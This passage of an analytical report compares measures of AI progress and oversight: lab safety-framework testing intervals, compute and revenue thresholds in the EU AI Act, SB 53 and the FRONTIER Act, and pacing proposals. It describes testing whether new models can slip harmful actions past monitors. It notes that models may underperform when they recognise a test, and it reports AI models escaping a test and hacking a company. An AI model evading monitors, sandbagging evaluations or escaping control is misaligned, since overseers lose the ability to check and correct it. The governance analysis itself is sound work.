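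The remaining measure, the capability gap between overseers and the systems they oversee, comes closest to what we want to predict, because a law, an audit or a monitor fails when AI systems have abilities its designers didn't prepare for. The other measures matter largely through their effect on this gap. A delay of a given length opens a larger gap when progress is faster, and compute and reviewers help to the extent that they let overseers catch more.

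But the gap on the oversight task itself is a more useful measure than the gap in general capability. In the games, a 400-point gap in general capability was compatible with success rates from 9% to 52%, and in Gan's pause, the response time fell while the gap stayed the same. To measure the gap on the oversight task, testers could have the newest model try to sneak harmful actions past the current monitor, record how many the monitor catches, and repeat the test with each new model. If the catch rate fell from 95% to 85%, the share of attempts that got through would have tripled, regardless of any change in the safety budget.

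Such tests can also be inaccurate, because a model that recognizes a test may not try as hard as it otherwise would. They measure only the current catch rate, so to make a forecast, overseers have to combine it with the pace of progress and the time they need to respond. For example, the catch rate might fall by 2 percentage points for every 5-point rise in ECI, and a better monitor might take six months to build. At the recent pace of progress, the catch rate would then drop 3 percentage points before the new monitor was ready, or 6 if that pace doubled.

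Pachocki's proposal has a similar structure. As Kaplan describes it, developers would commit not to cross a capability limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. A developer following such a rule would have to measure oversight as carefully as capability, but much less data has been published on oversight. Anthropic has released years of loss figures for its models, but only one month of block rates and no detection rates.

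## Which measures trigger safety checks in AI companies' own rules?

Leading AI companies have published voluntary policies called safety frameworks. These name dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and say what the company will do when a model acquires them. Thorough tests for these abilities can take weeks, so a company has to decide how much its models may change before it tests them again. Early frameworks measured that change in effective compute, and usually in elapsed time as well.

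### Effective compute plus a clock

Anthropic (2023) committed to testing its models after every fourfold rise in effective compute, including during training runs, and every three months. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for tests after every twofold rise. In its Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold rise and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning, the further training that follows pretraining.

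Anthropic added the three-month rule to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools, which effective compute can miss. In practice, it re-tested its most capable model every three months. Anthropic defined effective compute as roughly the compute a model would have needed if training techniques had not improved, and suggested estimating it from measured capabilities, such as loss on a test set. But pretraining loss barely reflects improvements made after pretraining, so a company that tracked only loss could have gone from GPT-4o to o3 without coming noticeably closer to its next test. The compute rule covers large training runs that produce a big jump within weeks, before the next three-month test is due.

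Anthropic also left a margin for progress between tests. It aimed to have its tests give a warning at about a sixth of the effective compute at which it expected real danger. Suppose danger begins at 600 units, so the warning level is 100. A model tested at 99 units gives no warning, and the next test comes at four times that, or 396 units. That test should give a warning, and if effective compute grows 12-fold a year, Anthropic has about two months to finish it before training reaches 600. After a warning, the company had to pause training if it lacked the safeguards for the next level of risk.

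### How often each rule requires a test

If effective compute grows g-fold a year, a k-fold rise takes

months between tests = 12 × ln k ÷ ln g

In the second column of figures below, algorithmic progress is twice as fast. When effective compute grows 12-fold a year, with equal contributions from training compute and algorithms, each grows about 3.5-fold. At double speed, algorithms make two years of gains in one, so they improve 3.5², or about 12-fold, and effective compute grows about 42-fold.

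| Framework | Rise that requires a test | Months at 12-fold growth | Months at 42-fold growth | Clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | 2-fold | 3.3 | 2.2 | No fixed interval |
| Anthropic, 2023 | 4-fold | 6.7 | 4.5 | 3 months |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | 6-fold | 8.7 | 5.8 | 3 months |

The companies' compute intervals differ widely, but their calendar deadlines make the resulting test schedules nearly the same. If effective compute grew 12-fold a year, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would test every three months because of their deadlines, and OpenAI every 3.3 months because of compute. Anthropic's fourfold rule would regularly require a test before its deadline only if effective compute grew more than 256-fold a year (4⁴). If algorithmic progress doubled, only OpenAI would have to test more often.

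The compute intervals are also hard to apply. Training compute is growing 3.5-fold a year, and Ho's range for algorithmic progress is 2-fold to 50-fold a year, so a fourfold rise in effective compute could take from 3.2 to 8.5 months. A company knows its own training compute and has better data than outsiders, but it still has to choose a capability measure and a reference method before it can say when the next test is due.

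### Looser intervals

In October 2024, Anthropic loosened its rule to require tests after a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements after pretraining. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), teams testing every three months had to put frequent tests ahead of more comprehensive ones and better methods. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, the change doubled the time between tests and let effective compute grow 3.5-fold between them instead of 1.9-fold. Anthropic also dropped the sixfold margin, saying the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict exactly how large a margin it needed.

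The current version, in effect since July 8, 2026, has no effective-compute interval. Instead, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering its models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed. For a model it uses only internally, it must publish this analysis within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

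Whether a model is "significantly" more capable can depend on the test. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes an internal model, Model 2, that scored only 1.5 points above Claude Mythos 5 on Anthropic's version of the ECI, or about a month of progress. On a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. That gap could justify a new analysis, even though the ECI result makes Model 2 look like a minor update.

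The other two companies also moved away from fixed multiples of compute. OpenAI's April 2025 framework ties testing mainly to new models, new deployments and substantial increases in capability. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework calls for regular tests, and extra tests for models that may be far more capable than their predecessors.

Comparing a new model with an old one has practical advantages over counting effective compute. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes in *Frontier Capability Assessments* how developers can clear a weaker model by showing that it scores lower on relevant benchmarks than a model they already consider safe. This leaves them more time for models near the frontier. The Forum also recommends tracking perplexity during training, since it can give a signal before ordinary benchmarks do. But it warns that a new ability, such as using a computer,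 may need its own assessment even if the model's benchmark scores are lower.

Dropping the compute interval made little difference at the old pace of progress, because the calendar interval usually triggered a test first. It matters more if progress speeds up, because effective compute then takes less time to grow fourfold, while the calendar interval stays the same. If Anthropic's effective compute now grows twice as fast as in the example, or 144-fold a year, the old fourfold rule would require a test every 3.3 months. The current policy allows up to six months between risk reports, unless Anthropic judges that a new model needs a separate analysis.

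### Anthropic's threshold for the pace of progress

One part of Anthropic's policy does respond to acceleration. Its threshold for automated AI research has two alternative conditions. The first is that AI could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second, which Anthropic calls "dramatic acceleration", has two parts:

- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect, and at twice the fastest rate it sustained over at least three model generations, in the absence of significant AI contributions to research.
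- It is plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend would probably lead to even more acceleration.

Anthropic explains that doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. If training compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow 3-fold a year, effective compute grows 9-fold a year, and doubling the rate means growing 81-fold (9²) in a year. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate, because labor is only one input to progress.

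Before anyone can apply this threshold, they have to settle a baseline, a capability measure, and how much of the acceleration AI caused.

#### The baseline

METR used March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline. Progress in that period was roughly 15 points a year on Anthropic's version of the ECI, so a doubling would require about 30 points a year. A slower baseline would make the threshold easier to reach, but Anthropic limits that choice by requiring the fastest sustained period. The period must also cover at least three model generations, which keeps one exceptional model from setting the baseline. Anthropic also requires that AI did not contribute significantly to research during the period. If AI already helped a good deal in 2025, that year's pace is too high to serve as the baseline.

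The comparison with expected progress raises a different problem, because AI could double the pace of progress relative to what would have happened without it and still leave the pace unchanged. This would happen if ideas became harder to find and AI offset a slowdown that would have halved the pace. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that this would not cross the threshold, because the trend might continue. The threshold is meant to catch the start of recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

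#### The capability measure

The policy refers to "aggregate capabilities" without naming an index. In 2025 Anthropic described an earlier version of the threshold in terms of effective scaling, which suggests measuring effective compute. METR relied on Anthropic's version of the ECI in its public assessment. A test based on pretraining loss could give a very different result, since OpenAI's progress accelerated roughly sevenfold on that measure.

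The estimate also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's estimate was at least 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's assessment. METR's estimate reached 1.9 only because it included unreleased models. An outside reviewer with access only to released models would therefore have been more likely to conclude that Anthropic was below the threshold.

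Even with a fixed index, scores are too noisy to show quickly whether the pace of progress has doubled. If the baseline is 15 points a year, 1.8 times that pace and 2.2 times that pace differ by only 3 points after six months, which is within the margin of error for a single model. Using several models would help, but a clear answer could still take a year or more, and the threshold is meant to give warning sooner.

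#### AI's share of the acceleration

The policy requires only that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and METR's guess of about 80% easily meets that condition. The comparison with expected progress is stricter if "expected" means expected without AI. METR's guess implies that, without AI, Anthropic would be improving at about 1.2 times its old rate. Its actual pace is 1.9 times the old rate, which is only about 1.6 times the rate without AI, so on METR's central figures Anthropic would fall short of this part of the threshold.

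This calculation is rough because METR was highly uncertain about AI's share. It still shows how much the wording matters, because on the same data Anthropic can be close to twice its old pace but well short of twice the pace it would have without AI.

### Has Anthropic crossed the threshold?

In May 2026, METR found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report's argument left out the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

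In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

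This criticism seems fair. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to measure, but readers could take "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean that Anthropic had a comfortable margin. In November, METR considered it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by July. Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had crossed it.

Anthropic's own position changed within days. It had written in its stock-market prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic amended the prospectus on November 10 to say that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based the decision on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on evidence from its existing models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, it wrote that it did not think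 that model had met the threshold, although it was uncertain.

Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other about where the company's research is heading. The policy allows for this by covering acceleration that Anthropic expects as well as acceleration it observes. That makes sense for an early warning, because a change of pace takes a long time to confirm. But outsiders can't easily check an expectation, especially one based on internal models and unpublished forecasts.

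### What Anthropic has to do now

Crossing the threshold does not automatically require Anthropic to slow down. The policy lists these measures for the company:

- Complete ambitious security projects aimed at protecting its systems from the best-resourced attackers.
- Keep central logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats, suspicious behavior and problems in training.
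- Assess its models' alignment systematically, using interpretability research and tests of its own auditing methods.
- Find ways around its safeguards more effectively than the participants in its public bug bounty program do.
- Publish risk reports on this work and have at least one independent outside expert review them.

Anthropic had finished one of these goals before it announced that it had met the threshold. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed its internal red-teaming goal on October 6, almost three months early. Anthropic compared an automated system with bug bounties that had run from April to September. The goal concerned safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, so reaching it gives little evidence about whether Anthropic can control AI systems that do research.

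The outside review is a firmer obligation. Once a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic must obtain a full external review of any risk report whose redactions prevent readers from judging its conclusions. Reviewers receive the private report within a week of the company's board receiving it and have 30 days to comment publicly. They can criticize Anthropic's reasoning and redactions, but the policy doesn't let them stop a model.

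Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic would have had to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. It changed this because it believes that pausing while others continue could let developers with weaker protections set the pace. It now promises to delay development in two situations: when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, and when competitors with such models all have strong safeguards that it has yet to match. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but it does not commit to doing so.

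Critics object to the weak consequences and to Anthropic's freedom to change its own rules. Mowshowitz finds the new wording of the research threshold harder to parse but acceptable, yet expects companies to rewrite or ignore a threshold if they cross it in a way that seems harmless. Mowshowitz argues that they should honor it anyway, because such commitments are meant to settle the response in advance. Anthropic last revised the research threshold on July 8, one week before the coverage date of the August report. The clarification had a reasonable basis, but a company that can redefine a threshold while approaching it will struggle to convince outsiders that the threshold constrains it.

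Others object to Anthropic accelerating at all. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, and its chair, Max Tegmark, criticized the company for racing toward AI that can build itself. Better logs and outside reviews would not address that objection. Anthropic suggests that it may make sense to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding duties. These would give it a basis for acting before its pace had doubled.

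## How well do compute and money thresholds in law hold up?

A law on advanced AI must specify which models and companies it covers, usually before anyone knows how dangerous the next model will be. Most such laws set a fixed threshold for training compute, and many add a monetary one. A company can revise the thresholds in its own safety policy whenever it likes, but changing one in a statute takes an amendment or a formal rule, and training methods keep improving in the meantime.

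### The main thresholds

| Law or bill | Training compute | Money | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 operations | None | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Over 10^26 | None | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | Over 10^26 | Training cost over $100 million | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million a year, for the fuller duties | In force |
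| New York RAISE Act | Over 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million a year, after amendments | Enacted |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Over 10^26 | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending within 36 months, for the fuller duties | Bill in Congress |

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" when "the cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations. Its provider must then evaluate and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents, but can try to rebut the presumption. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

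President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on training runs above 10^26 operations. It set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, because even a small one could help someone make a pathogen. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, but state law uses the same 10^26 threshold.

SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Developers who meet only the compute test must publish a high-level transparency report (California Assembly analysis). Developers who meet the compute test and have over $500 million in revenue must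 also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act with compute-cost thresholds of $100 million for an ordinary frontier model and $5 million for a model distilled from one. Amendments then brought the definitions close to California's. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) records.

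The federal FRONTIER Act has three tiers. The lowest covers anyone who trains a model past the compute threshold, and the table gives the test for "large" developers, as summarized by PolicyRisk. For "very large" developers, the two dollar thresholds rise to $5 billion and $10 billion, which, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, would cover roughly five companies. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the sponsors, released an updated version in November that adds a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement.

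Two other federal proposals from 2026 go beyond disclosure and audits. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. A badly placed threshold would matter more under either proposal than under SB 53, where covering a harmless model usually just means some paperwork.

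### The case for compute

A developer can calculate training compute before a run begins:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second × utilization × seconds

Suppose a company plans to train a model on 50,000 H100 chips for 60 days. Each chip can perform about 10^15 operations per second, and training typically achieves perhaps 40% of that. The total is 50,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 5.2 million seconds, or just over 10^26 operations. The company knows in advance that it will cross the American threshold, and an auditor can later check the figure against records of which chips ran and for how long.

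Benchmark scores don't offer this, because nobody can measure them until the model exists. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, adds that frontier training is so expensive that a compute threshold doesn't affect most universities and small companies. At $2 per chip-hour, the run above would cost about $144 million.

The article also explains why legislators might want a threshold well below the point of known danger. Loss falls smoothly with compute, but particular abilities can appear abruptly. Early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, and then scores jumped. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, but the jumps would still matter to a regulator if the ability is useful only when the model gets every step right.

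These arguments support using compute as a first filter. *Training Compute Thresholds* recommends using compute to decide which developers must notify the government and test their models, and then using the test results to decide what precautions are needed. Under such a system, the developer of a harmless model above the threshold has to notify the government and run some tests. It is worse to miss a dangerous model below the threshold, because that model may never be tested.

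### Objections to compute thresholds

Sara Hooker's *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too unstable for a fixed threshold. Newer small models often outperform older large ones, and developers can improve a model through better data or more inference compute while adding little to its training compute.

This is a good reason not to rank models by compute. It is a weaker objection to using compute as a filter, which only has to select dangerous models for further scrutiny. But Hooker's examples also suggest that a dangerous model could eventually need less compute than the threshold, in which case the filter would miss it.

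The legal scholar Nicholas Caputo argues in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) that legislators treated larger pretraining runs as the main source of progress just as companies were turning to reasoning models. The EU threshold might miss those models unless regulators interpret "cumulative amount of computation" quite broadly. The Act also regulates "models", although much of the risk may come from agents and systems built around them.

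Caputo wrote in January 2025, when companies were reportedly disappointed with their latest pretraining runs. Pretraining has since improved again, as OpenAI's loss curve shows, so the suggestion that it was reaching a limit now looks weak. The legal objection holds either way, as long as capability can rise a lot through methods that the law doesn't count.

SB 53 partly meets the objection by explicitly counting compute used for reinforcement learning. The EU also counts compute used to generate synthetic training data. Neither law counts the compute used when people run the finished model, so two models with equal training compute are measured the same even if one runs for an hour before answering and the other answers at once.

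Whether a law applies can depend on which operations are counted. Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10^25 operations for pretraining, 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning and 2 × 10^25 to generate training data with another model. The EU's method counts all three, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26. SB 53's definition doesn't mention data generation, and without it the total is 9 × 10^25, which is below California's threshold. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute.

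### How a fixed threshold ages

Suppose legislators choose 10^26 because they expect models trained with that much compute to be dangerous. If methods become e times as efficient each year, then after t years a developer can reach the same capability with

10^26 ÷ e^t operations

The best estimates of e in research on algorithmic progress, including work by Ho and colleagues, range from about 3 to 10, and each is very uncertain.

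| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed after one year | After two years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 5 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 3.3 years |
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 years |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.3 years |
| 10-fold | 10^25 | 10^24 | 1 year |

At any of these rates, the model would fall below California's threshold within a year. After two years, it would still be just above the EU threshold if gains were threefold a year, but well below both thresholds if they were sixfold.

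The table applies to matching an existing capability, which followers can often do more cheaply than the leader can advance. That makes it the right calculation for a law concerned with a particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, because the danger is the same no matter which follower builds the model.

A fixed threshold also covers too many models as more developers can afford to cross it. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will exceed 10^26. Many will be far behind the frontier by then. Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to either cope with many models or raise the threshold over time.

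Raising the threshold would keep the law focused on the frontier, but it would also exempt more models as capable as those that originally worried legislators. To keep covering those models, legislators would have to lower the threshold by a factor of three to ten every year, and the law would eventually cover student projects. They therefore have to decide whether to target the most advanced models of the day or a fixed level of danger. *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges in a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

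A threshold based on training cost becomes outdated even faster, because chips get cheaper as well. The $144 million run described above would have exceeded SB 1047's $100 million test. If compute per dollar improves 1.49-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, the same run would cost about $97 million a year later and fall outside the bill. If methods also improve 3-fold to 6-fold a year, the effective compute that $100 million buys would grow 4.5-fold to 9-fold a year. SB 1047 required a model to meet both the compute and cost tests, so the cost test would have come to determine which models the bill covered.

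### What Anthropic's disclosure changes

On December 4, 2026, Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released during the year, including some that advanced the frontier, used under 10^26 operations. A forum discussion, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), cites a clarification from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training. The commenter Vladimir Nesov thinks the word "most" allows for the largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more.

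The disclosure makes little difference under EU law. A Claude model could use 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of 10^26, and still be at twice the European threshold. Only a model that used less than 10^25 would avoid the presumption, and the Commission could still designate it.

Some duties in California's SB 53 depend on the model as well as the company. According to the National Law Review, all frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. A Claude model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations is not legally a frontier model, so SB 53 doesn't require that report for it, however capable it is. Anthropic publishes detailed system cards anyway, but it could stop doing so for such models without breaking this part of the law.

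Company-wide duties are harder to avoid. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model or started to train one, and a training run counts from the day it begins if the developer intends it to use more than 10^26 operations. If Anthropic has trained a single model above that threshold, it is a frontier developer, and its revenue makes it a large one. It must then publish a safety framework even if all its other models are below the threshold.

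The count also includes later training. If a company takes a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations and adds 3 × 10^25 of pretraining and reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the modified model is covered. Nesov thinks Anthropic and OpenAI are both probably extending the pretraining of existing models in this way, so some updates might cross the threshold even though the original release didn't.

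The more serious gap concerns new companies. A startup with methods as good as Anthropic's could train one model that matches a frontier Claude using 7 × 10^25 operations, and it would not be a frontier developer under SB 53. The FRONTIER Act would not cover it either, because all of its tiers start at the same compute threshold. Kaplan's December statement means that developers could already reach the frontier with fewer than 10^26 operations in 2026.

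The disclosure also weakens the forecasts of how many models will cross each threshold, because they rely on outside estimates of training compute. If those estimates are generally too high, as Kaplan says they have been for Claude, fewer models will exceed the thresholds than Kumar and Manning expect, and more of the capable models will fall below them.

### Regulating companies instead of models

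In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan instead proposed applying the main duties to companies that spend above a certain amount on AI research and development, such as $1 billion a year. Financial regulators similarly supervise a bank as a whole as well as its individual products.

A spending test has clear advantages for risks that arise inside a company. Theft of a model's weights, poor supervision of AI agents and automated research can all cause harm before any release. These risks involve many models, experiments and employees at once, and a spending test covers the whole operation. The test also still applies when a new training method cuts the compute needed for one model, as long as the company spends the savings on more research, as leading companies have done so far.

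The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) adopts part of the idea by tying coverage to substantial research spending. In a statement from Rep. Obernolte's office, Rep. Scott Franklin praised this approach for leaving smaller companies free to innovate. The bill counts money paid for development, training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation, whether the company books it as an expense or as a capital investment. Its $1 billion threshold for large developers is low by industry standards. OpenAI spent about $19 billion on research and development in 2025, so it would have reached the threshold in under three weeks.

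Counting spending regardless of its accounting treatment stops companies from hiding it in their books, but it doesn't make buying chips comparable to renting them. Cottier and colleagues' estimates for GPT-4 imply that one company could pay $800 million for the necessary chips while another rented the same computation for roughly $80 million. If both counted the full amount as development spending, the buyer would be most of the way to the threshold after one model, while the renter would need more than twelve models to reach it.

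Revenue is easier to check than research spending, because companies already report it to tax authorities and investors. But it is a poor measure of danger, because a laboratory can raise billions and train frontier models before it sells anything. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls this the "Ilya loophole", after Ilya Sutskever, whose company Safe Superintelligence had raised large sums without offering a product. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that an earlier federal draft would have exempted such a laboratory entirely, because it applied a revenue threshold even to ordinary frontier developers.

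Revenue tests can also lag. SB 53 uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, so a company that passes $500 million in February 2027 becomes a large developer in January 2028. At the recent pace of progress, the best models would gain about 14 ECI points in those eleven months.

The following comparison uses four invented developers, each of which offers its model in the EU. The spending figures are yearly and have stayed the same for three years.

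| Developer | EU AI Act | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, July text | Spending over $1 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry leader: 5 × 10^26 operations, $20 billion revenue, $10 billion spending | Covered | Fuller duties | Top tier | Covered |
| Laboratory without products: 2 × 10^26 operations, no revenue, $1.5 billion spending | Covered | Basic duties | Basic duties | Covered |
| Efficient large company: 6 × 10^25 operations, $2 billion revenue, $1.5 billion spending | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
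| Efficient startup: 6 × 10^25 operations, $100 million revenue, $150 million spending | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The spending test covers the efficient large company, which both American compute tests miss, but not the startup, whose model might be just as capable. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach therefore works better if the main risks come from large research operations than if they come from a dangerous ability spreading to many developers.

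According to PolicyRisk, the FRONTIER Act counts a developer as large only if it meets both a revenue threshold and a spending threshold, so a laboratory without products has only basic duties. Requiring either threshold instead of both would close that gap. A large company efficient enough to stay below the compute threshold would still escape, because a developer must cross that threshold first.

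Even a company well over every financial threshold can cause harm that the law doesn't address. In 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. SB 53 didn't cover the incident, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). OpenAI's 2025 revenue was 26 times the law's threshold, so a lower threshold would have made no difference. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but later asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

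### Keeping thresholds up to date

SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to recommend, by January 1, 2027 and every year after that, whether to change the law's definitions. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Those criteria favor compute over capability scores, which developers learn only after training.

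However, the department can only recommend changes. If legislators adopted its first proposal in the autumn of 2027 and the change took effect the following January, methods would have improved for another year after the department reported. At sixfold annual gains, a capability that took 10^26 operations at the time of the report would then take only 1.7 × 10^25.

Thresholds can change faster if an agency has the power to change them. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes how Congress can write a general definition and let an agency maintain a more technical one. The California Legislature's *SB 1047* would have required new regulations every year, and the European Commission can amend the EU threshold. In the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a Commerce Department official could increase the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by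 rule, according to Rep. Trahan's office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Increasing them would exempt companies that fall behind the frontier but wouldn't help with efficient models, which would require a lower threshold.

A threshold could also move automatically. Kumar and Manning considered a rule that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, and forecast that it would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year rather than a growing number. But the threshold would rise with the largest run. In mid-2026, the largest known run was about 5 × 10^26 operations, which would have put the threshold at about 5 × 10^25, and a frontier Claude model could have fallen below that. The rule also requires regulators to know the size of the largest run, which its developer may keep secret.

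Designation deals more directly with models that are dangerous for their size. The European Commission can look at a model's benchmarks, number of users and other evidence, and apply the systemic-risk duties even if the model used less than 10^25 operations. But the Commission has to notice the model first. Caputo expects this to become harder if many more companies reach the frontier, because officials could no longer watch just a few well-known ones. Companies also can't know before training whether the Commission will designate their model, whereas compute thresholds were supposed to let them predict whether the duties would apply.

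California may come to rely less on thresholds. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published in November, sets out recommendations that include baseline standards for all AI companies and independent testing throughout training and deployment. Hashim and colleagues report that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with the legislature on them from January. If some duties applied to every company, keeping a model below 10^26 operations would no longer exempt its developer from all of them. Legislators would still need some test of size or capability to decide who must undergo the most expensive checks.

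Combining tests can fill particular gaps, but the effect depends on how legislators join them. Adding a test with "or" expands a law's coverage, while adding one with "and" shrinks it because a company must then meet every test. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot measure, lists tests for valuation, capital raised, research spending, revenue, compute and number of employees, alongside a separate capability requirement. The New York legislature's original $5 million test for distilled models was narrower. It addressed one known way to get a capable model cheaply and wouldn't have affected small developers who trained from scratch.

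The simplest way to cover efficient models is to lower the compute threshold, but investors resist this. A bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in October would have set the threshold at 10^25 operations. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objected that the bill would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". Sacks has a point about the numbers, since 10^25 operations cost about $14 million at $2 per H100-hour, which many startups can afford.

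Adding a revenue or spending floor would protect those startups, but it would also exempt the efficient newcomers that a lower threshold is meant to catch. Keeping the first duty light avoids much of this conflict. The law could require developers above 10^25 operations to notify the regulator and run a short set of standard tests for the most dangerous abilities, with audits and stricter security only for those whose models score high. A startup with an unremarkable model would lose perhaps a few days. One that had matched the frontier for $14 million would face the same scrutiny as a much larger company.

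## Should limits on the pace of AI development be set in months, compute or capability?

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter about slowing down. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* quotes it. Anthropic's chief executive took up the phrase two months later. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks has time to keep up. OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk responded favorably, according to Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*

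In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) distinguishes pacing, which means choosing a speed, from a pause, which means stopping and later starting again. Leicht also complains that no one knows how pacing would work. A rule could limit the compute used for research, make companies wait some months before using new models, or forbid models above a certain level of capability.

### Capping the compute used for capability research

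Dean and Larsen propose that companies first disclose how they use their compute and then limit the share that goes to capability research. In their example, that share starts at 66%, including a little customer use that feeds back into training. The company moves the compute above the limit to customers and safety research, so it can keep its chips in use and earn money from most of them.

To make the disclosures, a company would convert the hours its logs show on different chips into one unit, sort the workloads into categories and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check them. The company would also describe a random sample of about 30 projects that it had not counted as capability research, with bigger projects more likely to be chosen. Dean and Larsen suggest starting with the safety framework that California's SB 53 already requires, because a company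 can be penalized for misreporting there.

They don't think this basic version could verify a slowdown. A company that is losing its lead because of a cap has a strong reason to run experiments on someone else's chips or to label capability research as something else. Their additional audit measures address these two problems, among others.

#### Where a delay of one year comes from

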